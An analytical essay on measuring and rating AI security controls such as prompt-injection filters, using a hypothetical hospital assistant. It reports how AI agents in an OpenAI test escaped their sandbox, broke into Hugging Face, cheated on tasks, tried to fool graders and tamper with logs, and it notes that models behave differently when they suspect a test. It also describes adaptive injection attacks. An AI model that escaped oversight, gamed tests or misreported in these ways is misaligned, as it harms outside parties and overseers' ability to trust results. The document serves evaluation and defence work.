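For a given average success rate, differences between scenarios can only make the measured curve lower than the formula's. Identical attempts can lower it too. If someone sends the hospital 20 copies of the same letter and the filter gives them all the same score, the last 19 add little to the attacker's chances. But the measured curve can also rise above the formula's, because the formula assumes that the attacker learns nothing from failure. An attacker who can see what went wrong each time and rewrites the letter may become more likely to succeed with each attempt.

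A buyer therefore needs the measured curve, but few developers publish one. In 2026, the technology news site VentureBeat compared safety documents from four developers and found that only Anthropic showed how success rates rose with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for known attacks. A hospital whose assistant runs on a model without a published curve would have to measure the curve itself.

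### What a clean test can prove

Suppose the hospital tries 300 malicious letters and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be about 1%, since a filter that lets through 1% of attacks has a 0.99^300, or 4.9%, chance of a clean result. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the rate p for which

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

where n is the number of tests. For 300 tests it is 0.99%. Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives nearly the same answer and is easier to remember.

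The hospital wanted at most one wrong cancellation for every 100 malicious letters. Showing this takes about 300 letters without a wrong cancellation. It also wanted at most one in 10,000 ordinary sessions, which takes about 30,000 sessions without one. If one of the malicious letters did cause a wrong cancellation, the hospital would need to test about 475 letters in total to support the same 1% limit.

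These numbers hold only if the tests are independent, and repeated attempts at the same scenario usually aren't. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 in 110 web-browsing scenarios, with ten attempts at each, and no attack succeeded while its strongest safeguards were on. Treating these as 1,100 independent attempts gives an upper limit of 0.27% on the attack success rate, while counting each scenario once gives 2.7%. The higher limit is safer because ten attempts at one scenario may all fail for the same reason.

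A confidence limit also applies only to attacks like those in the test. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) discusses a trial in which 6,000 injection attempts failed. By the arithmetic above, the success rate for such attempts is probably below 0.05%, but Willison warns that the trial doesn't guarantee that a more sophisticated approach would fail. He still advises against using a language model where an injection could do irreversible damage.

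Another source of doubt is that a model may be more careful when it suspects a test, which would make its measured success rates too low. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 suspected an evaluation more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the two models' behaviour in real use harder to predict. The hospital can reduce this problem by mixing test letters with real ones and using ordinary names and dates.

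### Attackers who adapt

A fixed list of attacks becomes less useful once suppliers have seen it, because they can train a filter to recognise those attacks while leaving it weak against new ones. Anthropic warns that fixed lists can give a false sense of security, and cites *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025), which reports that stronger, adaptive attacks got past existing defences against prompt injection.

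Anthropic's coding tests show how much the success rate depends on the attacker. Gray Swan built an automated attacker that improves with practice and trained it on the same 40 scenarios used in the tests. It then built a stronger version by training for longer on more varied attacks. Each version made 200 attempts at every scenario. The table gives results for three models, all with extended reasoning on.

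| Attacker and model | Successful attempts without probes | With probes | Reduction | Scenarios with at least one success: without probes, then with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier attacker, Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 78% | 31, then 18 |
| Earlier attacker, Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 85% | 27, then 11 |
| Earlier attacker, Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 0.09% | 70% | 7, then 5 |
| Stronger attacker, Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 77% | 38, then 36 |
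| Stronger attacker, Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 80% | 40, then 40 |
| Stronger attacker, Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% | 19% | 36, then 35 |

For Fable 5.1, the probes cut successful attempts by about 77% for both attackers, and a supplier could fairly advertise that figure. But for the stronger attacker, the number of scenarios with at least one success fell only from 38 to 36. The probes would make a single attempt much less likely to succeed, but would barely hinder an attacker who can keep trying.

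The stronger attacker also changed the ranking of the models. Without probes, Opus 5 was more robust than Fable 5.1 against the earlier attacker but less robust against the stronger one. For Sonnet 5, the benefit of the probes fell from 70% to 19%. A hospital that chose a model or filter based on the earlier results might have chosen differently with the later ones.

These tests are harsher than most real attacks in some ways. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the details of their target, and that they are more likely to be detected if they try repeatedly. The tests may be too lenient in other ways. Gray Swan trained the earlier attacker against older Claude models and then ran it unchanged on the new ones, so it adapted to the scenarios but not to the newest models. Someone who wants to attack the hospital might be able to buy the same filter and practise on it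 in private. The hospital should therefore report separate results for a fixed set of attacks and for testers who can practise against the filter.

### Two controls together

Suppose the input filter misses 10% of attacks and the output filter also misses 10%. If their mistakes are independent, both miss an attack 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. If both fail on exactly the same attacks, the figure is 10%, and the output filter adds nothing. In general,

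P(both miss) = P(input filter misses) × P(output filter misses, given that the input filter missed)

The hospital can measure this by running both filters on the same attacks. Suppose that, out of 1,000 attacks, each filter misses 100 and 60 get past both. The combined miss rate is 6%. The output filter stops 90% of attacks overall but only 40 of the 100 that get past the input filter, so its strength as an addition to the input filter is 40%.

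Controls that act at different points aren't necessarily independent. Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, so an attack has to get past both. But if an injected request looks like ordinary work, the probes may miss the text and the classifier may miss the resulting action for the same reason.

One control can make another problem worse, as when a safeguard against misuse sends requests to a model that is easier to trick. Anthropic runs a separate classifier to stop people from using its models for hacking. When this classifier blocks a request to Fable 5.1, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. In the coding tests with the earlier attacker, Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 had answered 95% of the requests that received a valid response. Attacks succeeded on 9.77% of those requests, and on none of the 369 that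 Fable 5.1 answered itself.

The comparison isn't perfect, because the classifier determined which requests went to which model, and Fable 5.1 might have failed on some of the requests sent to the other model. On Gray Swan's benchmark of fixed attacks, the two models had almost identical success rates. Still, nobody could have worked out the 9.26% rate for coding from separate tests of Fable 5.1 and the classifier. The hospital should test each control separately and also test the whole assistant with every control switched on.

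### How many alarms are real

A filter that detects most attacks can still raise mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. If the assistant receives one million requests, of which 100 are attacks, a filter that detects 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests will raise 95 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 95 | 5 | 100 |
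| Harmless requests | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms (0.94%) are real. A clerk who spent two minutes on each alarm would need 336 hours to check them all, and would find a real attack about once every three and a half hours. After a few days of false alarms, many clerks would probably start to dismiss alarms without reading them.

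Raising the detection rate to 100% would barely help, since just under 1% of alarms would be real. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would cut the false alarms to about 100, and nearly half of all alarms would then be real. A supplier that advertises only its detection rate omits the false-alarm rate, which matters more for the clerk's workload.

The same filter would look much better in a test where half the requests are attacks, because about 99% of its alarms would be real. Suppliers often test on balanced sets like this because they need enough attacks to measure detection. The hospital can use the detection and false-alarm rates from such a test, but it has to recalculate the share of alarms that are real for its own traffic.

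Developers of large models face the same trade-off with their safeguards against misuse. When it released Fable 5, Anthropic acknowledged in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it had set the model's safeguards cautiously and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, though they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. By November, according to Help Net Security, early testing of Fable 5.2 showed about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic described the safeguards as equally robust.

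### Why low, moderate and high have no average

If a hospital averages its ratings for confidentiality, integrity and availability into one score, the result depends on the numbers it assigns to low, moderate and high. These are ordered categories, and their definitions do not set the distance between them.

| System | Ratings | Average if the levels are 1, 2 and 3 | Average if the levels are 1, 10 and 100 |
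|---|---|---|---|
| A | High, low, low | 1.7 | 34 |
| B | Moderate, moderate, moderate | 2.0 | 10 |

System B has the higher average on the first scale, and system A has the higher average on the second. Both scales preserve the order of the levels, so we can't tell from the ratings alone which system needs more protection.

An average can also hide a bad result on one property behind a good result on another. A filter that does nothing for confidentiality and a lot for integrity would get the same middling score as one that does a little for both. The hospital might buy either one to prevent leaks, but the first would not help. NIST's high-water mark avoids the arithmetic problem because taking the highest level uses only the order of the levels.

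If the hospital needs a single number, it can estimate how many dollars the control saves per year for each property and add the three estimates. This works because a dollar lost to a leak equals a dollar lost to downtime. The hospital would still have to put a price on a missed scan, and people can reasonably object to that. It should keep the three estimates next to the total so that someone with different priorities can recalculate it.

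### When a rating expires

A measured rating applies to the set-up the testers used, so changes to the set-up can make it obsolete, but the hospital doesn't need to repeat every test after every change. An input filter gives the same letter the same score whichever model reads it afterwards, so if the hospital replaces the assistant's model and keeps the same filter, the filter's detection and false-alarm rates still hold. Only the success rate of the attacks that get past the filter changes.

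| Change | What the hospital should test again |
|---|---|
| New filter version or threshold | Everything |
| New model, fallback model or system prompt | How often attacks succeed, with and without the filter |
| New tool, such as one that sends emails | Attacks that use the tool, including any new way to leak records |
| New kind of letter or patient message | The false-alarm rate |
| Someone publishes a new method of attack | Tests by people who can practise against the filter |

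An update can improve one result and worsen another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test included. But in tests of coding and computer use without the usual production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests from users at the lowest rate of the models Anthropic evaluated.

Ratings can also become outdated when the model stays the same. In July, *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) gave a success rate of 2.0% for 15 attempts against Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark. In the September results, the same model's rate was 4.8%. By then, Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results it reported, and begun testing with its blocking classifiers and fallback models switched on. The 2.0% was specific to an easier, or at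 least different, test, so the higher figure doesn't show that Opus 5 got worse.

Mistakes in testing are another reason to withdraw a rating. Gray Swan discovered that some Claude models had been reasoning at length in runs it had labelled "without thinking", and Anthropic published corrected results. A hospital that had copied the old figures could tell that they came from the affected runs only if it had also recorded the test settings.

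The hospital should also set an end date in case nobody reports a change. A supplier may update a rented model without announcing it, and attackers keep improving. Three months would be reasonable for a filter that reads letters from outsiders, given how often developers release new models, though no test result supports that exact period.

### A rating record for the input filter

The hospital needs to define its ratings before it tests the filter. It could call a control strong if it stops at least 90% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, partial if it stops 50% to 90%, and weak if it stops fewer. These words are less likely than "high" or "moderate" to be confused with impact levels. The hospital applies these thresholds to the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the reduction, so a supplier is unlikely to earn a better rating through a lucky result in a small test.

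All the figures in the record below are invented. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Control | Input filter, version 2.3, blocking threshold 0.80 |
| Rest of the set-up | Version numbers of the model and system prompt on file; no fallback model; output filter and clerk's check switched off |
| Property and loss | Integrity: the assistant requests a cancellation that the patient didn't ask for |
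| Attacker | Can put text into a referral letter; has no staff account; can't alter the weights |
| Fixed test | 500 malicious letters, each tried once with the filter off and once with it on |
| Successes with the filter off | 150 of 500, or 30% (26% to 34%) |
| Successes with the filter on | 15 of 500, or 3.0% (1.8% to 4.9%), all among the 150 above |
| Reduction | 90% (84% to 94%) |
| Adaptive test | 50 scenarios, ten attempts at each; the testers learned after each attempt whether it had worked |
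| Scenarios with at least one success | 45 with the filter off; 20 with it on, all among the 45 |
| Reduction | 56% (41% to 69%) |
| Rating for integrity | Partial against fixed attacks; weak against attackers who adapt |
| Rating for confidentiality | None, because nobody tested for leaks |
| Cost to availability | Blocks 50 of 5,000 harmless messages and letters, or 1.0% (0.8% to 1.3%); blocks 9 of 200 questions about medicines, or 4.5% (2.4% to 8.3%) |
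| Share of alarms that are real | About 0.9%, if one item in 10,000 is an attack and the filter detects 90% |
| Tested by | An outside company that the supplier doesn't pay |
| Expires | Three months after the test, or earlier if the set-up changes |

The filter misses the top rating against fixed attacks even though its measured reduction is exactly 90%, because the true figure could be as low as 84%. A larger test might raise the rating to "strong", but only if the measured reduction was above 90%.

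The effect on availability takes more work to rate. The hospital's service target allowed the whole assistant to refuse up to 1% of harmless requests, and the input filter alone may refuse that many. The target for questions about medicines was 3%. The measured rate is higher, but 200 questions are too few to be sure that the true rate exceeds the target.

The filter also doesn't meet the hospital's limit of one wrong cancellation per 100 malicious letters, since three in 100 still lead to a cancellation request. The clerk may stop most of these requests, but the 15 letters that got past the filter may be the most natural-sounding, and so the hardest for a clerk to spot.

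Those 15 requests are too few to measure the clerk's performance. Even if the clerk rejected all of them, the true approval rate could be as high as 18%. The hospital can avoid that problem by testing the filter and the clerk together on all 500 letters, with the resulting requests mixed into the clerk's normal work. If none of the letters led to a cancellation, the upper limit on the attack's success rate against the whole process would be 0.6%, which is within what the hospital allows for this kind of attack.

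## Whether three properties are enough

Suppose a salesman who is also a patient logs in to the hospital's assistant. After several attempts, he gets it to explain which arguments are most likely to frighten elderly people into buying a useless supplement. The advice is accurate. The assistant has revealed nobody's record and changed no appointment, and it is still answering everyone else. Cases like this are the basis of an argument for adding to the triad:

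1. An authorised user can get harmful help from a model that is intact, available and leaks nothing.
2. This is a security failure.
3. So confidentiality, integrity and availability don't cover every security failure.

The first premise holds under both official sets of definitions, so the argument depends on the second. Nobody changed or destroyed any information, so there was no loss of integrity under the American definition. The advice was also accurate, which satisfies the ISO definition.

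### Is misuse a security failure?

The American statute comes close to treating the three properties as enough. It defines information security as protecting information and systems from unauthorized use, among other things, in order to provide confidentiality, integrity and availability. This leaves it unclear whether the definition covers unauthorized use that harms none of the three.

Qi and colleagues distinguish security, which protects a system from malicious outsiders, from safety, which protects the outside world from the system. The salesman's victims are outside the hospital's system, so the harm to them is a safety problem. But Qi and colleagues also regard a guardrail (a restriction on what the model will help with) as part of the system. Getting past it is a security failure even when the resulting answer is too naive to hurt anyone. They describe this as a failure of the guardrail's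 integrity.

This gives defenders of the triad a reply. If the hospital had a rule against helping with fraud and the salesman got around it, the assistant wasn't intact, so the first premise is false. If the hospital had no such rule, the assistant worked as designed. The hospital then has a bad policy but not a security breach, so the second premise is false.

A hospital could eliminate misuse by deleting its rules, but this objection applies to confidentiality too. Confidentiality depends on somebody's decision about who may see what, so a hospital could also eliminate leaks by declaring every record public.

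A better objection is that the reply changes the meaning of integrity. Neither official definition counts a broken usage rule as a loss of integrity, so the reply depends on the rule-based definition, under which integrity means that a system keeps its written rules. That definition can also cover confidentiality and availability. If a hospital writes rules against revealing records and replying late, every leak and every delay is also an integrity failure. The reply therefore preserves the triad but makes the integrity label much less informative.

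The second premise is therefore partly true. Bypassing a restriction on use is a security failure, and one can consistently call it an integrity failure. But an auditor who reads "integrity" on a report would expect a wrong cancellation or an altered file, and so would look for the wrong controls.

### Misuse as a separate class

NIST's taxonomy of attacks has a separate class for misuse of generative models, covering attackers who try to get around the restrictions a system's owner has placed on its use. The salesman example clearly fits this class.

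This change is limited because the taxonomy classifies what attackers want. NIST has not added a fourth property to FIPS 199, so a system still has no impact level for misuse. A hospital can use NIST's class to describe an attack without rating its assistant again.

The class still depends on the owner's rules, so two suppliers with different rules can't compare their misuse figures directly. Motives are also a difficulty, because some people feed a system hostile input out of curiosity or for fun, as Qi and colleagues point out. The hospital can't tell a user's motive from a prompt, so it would do better to count how often users get past a restriction than to guess why they tried.

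### Trust and autonomy

Aydin (2025), in *CIA+TA Risk Assessment for AI Reasoning Vulnerabilities*, proposes two new properties. Trust is justified confidence in what an AI system claims when someone may be manipulating it. Autonomy means that people keep their independent judgment when they use the system. Aydin also widens the original three properties, so that availability, for example, includes reasoning that stays good enough to use.

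The evidence comes from two earlier studies. In one, 12,180 trials tested language models from seven architectures against seven kinds of manipulation. Each kind had a baseline, an attack, and an attack with a defence in place. The defences were based on a protocol called "Think First, Verify Always". Aydin measures a defence as the previous section's formula does, by the share of successful attacks that it removes, and scores the risk of each kind of manipulation in three steps:

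1. Multiply the median attack success rate by the impact and by a factor for how much the models differ.
2. Rescale the seven results so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 10. This is the inherent risk.
3. Reduce the inherent risk by the median effect of the defence. This is the residual risk.

| Manipulation | Median success rate | Inherent risk | Successes removed by the defence (median) | Residual risk |
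|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model invents citations | 93.1% | 9.33 | 0% | 9.34 |
| Biased context gradually shifts its position | 86.7% | 8.91 | 8% | 8.23 |
| Conflicting goals spoil its decision | 66.7% | 5.65 | 0% | 5.65 |
| Role-play makes it ignore its limits | 21.7% | 0.00 | 100% | 0.00 |
| It adopts a false claim planted in its input | 55.9% | 5.21 | −32% | 6.87 |
| Too much material makes it miss what matters | 93.3% | 10.00 | 67% | 3.33 |
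| Emotional wording changes its recommendation | 94.4% | 9.64 | 2% | 9.41 |

The most useful result is that prompts telling a model to verify its sources made it more likely to adopt a planted falsehood, by 32% at the median and by 135% in the worst case. An increase of 135% would raise an attack's success rate from 20% to 47%. The hospital's scale of strong, partial and weak should also include a rating for controls that make an attack more likely to succeed.

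The risk scores are much less useful than the success rates. Role-play succeeded in more than a fifth of attacks but still got an inherent risk of zero, because the lowest of the seven always scores zero. Its residual risk would have been zero even if the defence had done nothing. If every attack became ten times less likely to succeed, all seven inherent scores would stay the same. Aydin set the impact to 1 throughout, so the scores also don't reflect how much harm each manipulation does. The paper suggests deployment thresholds, such as a residual risk below 5 for standard use, but only as illustrations.

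None of this establishes that trust and autonomy are separate properties. Aydin supports trust mainly with examples of invented citations and planted falsehoods, which ISO's definition of integrity already covers because they make information inaccurate. The support for autonomy comes from the other study, of 151 people, in which a three-minute lesson improved their security-related decisions by 7.87 percentage points overall. That is good evidence that the lesson works, but the study measured how well people decide, not whether an AI system respects their independence.

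Autonomy covers one case that the triad handles badly. Suppose the assistant steers patients towards the hospital's own scanner by mentioning its short waiting list and leaving out a cheaper clinic nearby. Every statement is true, and no record has leaked or changed. ISO's word "completeness" might cover the omission, but any short answer omits something. The problem is the influence on the patient's choice, which "autonomy" describes better than "integrity" does.

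### One game for safety and security

Villa and colleagues keep the triad for safety as well as security, and combine its three properties in a single game between a developer and an attacker. It uses their predicate φ, the test of whether a result is acceptable. The game goes as follows:

1. The developer trains the model in rounds. An attacker with the right permissions can look at the model between rounds and change the training data.
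2. The attacker may then study the finished model, either by inspecting it or only by sending it queries.
3. The attacker chooses a prompt. With permission, the attacker also chooses the context, such as a retrieved document.
4. The model produces a result.
5. The attacker wins if the result fails φ, unless the win was trivial.

The permissions describe different attackers. Someone who plants a sentence in a referral letter can change the context. The salesman needs only permission to send queries, since the attacker always chooses the prompt. He wins if he gets the advice, because φ covers harmlessness and the game's rules also apply to authorised users. Misuse is therefore a security failure in this game without a fourth property.

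But the game ends only in a win or a loss, so it doesn't show which property failed. To find out, the hospital would have to split φ into separate parts for leaks, wrong actions and so on. It could just as easily add a part for misuse. The game shows that one framework can handle all these failures, but it gives no reason to sort them into three groups instead of four.

φ also covers availability less well than Villa and colleagues suggest, because it receives only the prompt, the context and the result. A correct reply that arrives an hour late or costs $100 to compute would pass unless φ also checked time and cost.

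### Adding harm to the definition

Bieringer and colleagues keep the triad and add a condition. Besides an effect on one of the three properties, their definition of an AI security incident requires at least one of four kinds of harm:

- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
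- harm to property, communities or the environment

The condition excludes trivial events, such as a tampered reply that nobody read. It can't bring in misuse, because both parts have to be true. If the salesman's victims lose money, that is harm to property, but the event counts only if getting past the restriction was a loss of integrity, and that question is still unresolved.

Judging harm also takes practice. When three of the researchers used the scheme to describe five incidents, their tags overlapped by 71% on average, and they disagreed most about harm. Two of them had much less background in the subject than the third. The disagreement matters beyond the paper because ETSI, a European standards body, chose the scheme as the basis for a reporting standard.

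Bieringer and colleagues don't claim that confidentiality, integrity and availability cover all of security. They base their own definition on these three properties, but they also quote one from the 2018 edition of ISO/IEC 27000 that adds accountability, authenticity and reliability. They acknowledge that the scheme doesn't yet cover the offensive use of AI, AI agents or systems of several agents, all of which were involved in an incident in July 2026.

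### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and data sets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran them as agents in an environment that was supposed to be isolated, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. Without any human telling them to, agents got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for solutions to the test.

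Hugging Face's losses fit the triad. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal data sets and several credentials, which are losses of confidentiality. OpenAI adds in its technical report that the agents downloaded four private code repositories. The agents also ran their own commands on 41 production servers, which is a loss of integrity, although Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with the public models and data sets.

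Some of OpenAI's own losses also fit the three properties. The agents made an internal software service unavailable on 4 July. The agents also created 22 administrator accounts, which OpenAI later removed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary of the findings, states that customer data and products were not affected.

The triad works less well for another company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. The agents used its service for four days to attack someone else, storing stolen credentials and material for the attack in one of its customers' accounts. Apart from the use of that account, OpenAI found no evidence of any effect on the confidentiality, integrity or accessibility of the company's data or systems. The triad therefore captures little of this misuse.

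The hardest part to classify is OpenAI's failure as the developer. Part of it was a failure of ordinary security work. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or didn't act on several signs. On 27 June, for example, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced it to the test but decided they didn't need to stop the test. Describing this doesn't require a new property, because NIST's catalogue already includes monitoring and incident response, and a missed alert is a failure of those controls.

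The other part was the models' behaviour. OpenAI identifies four patterns behind it: cheating to get a higher score, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without authorisation, and adopting goals from other agents. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. OpenAI found that cheating had increased during training, and that training had sometimes rewarded it.

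As far as OpenAI reports, nobody had tampered with the models. Their weights were unchanged since training, so a signature check would have passed. Under the rule-based definition, the incident was still an integrity failure, because the agents broke a rule against touching outside systems. For Hugging Face, it was plainly an attack. But Villa and colleagues would classify it under safety, because they define security as protection against malicious actors other than the model itself. They attribute safety failures to a model's "inabilities", a word that poorly describes agents that broke into a hardened production system.

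The proposed additions don't help much either. NIST's misuse class covers people who get around an owner's restrictions, but here the model got around them by itself. The autonomy property that Aydin proposes protects human judgment from an AI system's influence, which is a different problem from an agent leaving its assigned task. The problem isn't one of explainability either, which is one of the qualities the AI Security Map considers alongside the triad. The table applies these positions to the three hard cases. Its entries are inferences, because none of the publications discusses the cases.

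| Case | NIST's taxonomy | CIA+TA | Villa and colleagues | Bieringer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The salesman gets past a restriction | Misuse | Integrity | Security failure, if φ forbids the advice | Incident only if this is a loss of integrity and harm follows |
| The assistant steers patients with true statements | No class | Autonomy | Safety failure, if φ forbids it | No incident, since there is no attacker |
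| OpenAI's agents leave their test | No class for the developer's failure | No clear match | Safety failure | Outside the scheme's present scope |

The agents also threatened the accuracy of the test itself. Two staff members from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) reports their findings, and Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, summarises it in a post of the same title. The agents found a way to cheat on every task within four hours, then spent days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting it. Some also tried to tamper with logs. OpenAI says the attempts it observed didn't alter the logs its graders and monitors use.

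A score obtained by cheating is inaccurate, so it counts as a loss of integrity under ISO's definition. It is also a problem for anyone who relies on test results to rate a control. If a model can find the answers, its score doesn't measure what the tester wanted to measure.

According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the outside researchers to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. The account of May and June, including the missed warnings and the training that rewarded cheating, therefore comes mainly from OpenAI's own investigation.

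### What a new property would cost

New properties overlap with the old ones. If the assistant invents a medical reference, one auditor could record a loss of trust and another a loss of integrity, and Schneier's broad view of integrity would support the second auditor. The existing three properties already overlap, as the dispute over poisoning showed, so overlap alone isn't a decisive objection to adding more. But each addition creates more pairs of labels to argue about, and going from three properties to five raises the number of pairs from three to ten.

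A new property also needs a measure. A tester can measure misuse by sending requests that the rules forbid and counting how many the model fulfils. The tester should report results for ordinary and determined users separately, because Qi and colleagues note that guardrails can reduce accidental harm while doing little against a skilled attacker. Autonomy is harder to measure. The hospital could plant wrong cancellation requests among real ones and count how often the clerk overrules the assistant, but it would use the same test to measure the clerk's check as a control for integrity.

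The biggest drawback of adding properties is that existing catalogues would need revising. Two more properties would expand CNSS's tables from nine columns to 15, and someone would have to decide on the new marks for every control. Until then, a supplier's claim that its filter protects "trust" would not correspond to anything in CNSS's tables or ISO's tags. More systems would also reach the top level under NIST's high-water mark, because each new property is another chance to be rated high.

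| Number of properties | Possible combinations of levels | Combinations that come out high overall |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | 19 (70%) |
| 4 | 81 | 65 (80%) |
| 5 | 243 | 211 (87%) |

These percentages come from counting combinations and don't predict how real systems would be rated. But a hospital whose assistant was rated high only for autonomy would have to start from the full high baseline.

Keeping only the three properties can also make some controls harder to find. OpenAI reports that adding ChatGPT's usual system prompt and surrounding software can make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the test. The effect was measured, though by OpenAI itself, and no catalogue has a column for this kind of loss. Filing the control under integrity would put it beside signed model files and input validation, where a team looking for ways to keep an agent within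 its task might not notice it.

Adding a tag is simpler than adding a property. ISO lets organisations create their own attributes, so the hospital could add one with two values, "misuse by a user" and "action outside the task", and leave the three property tags as they are. The output filter could keep #Confidentiality and also be tagged "misuse by a user" if tests showed that it stopped advice like the salesman's. The confirmation of cancellations could keep its integrity tag and also be tagged "action outside the task". Neither value would have an impact level or affect the high-water mark, and an auditor unfamiliar with them could still compare the hospital's other tags with ISO's.
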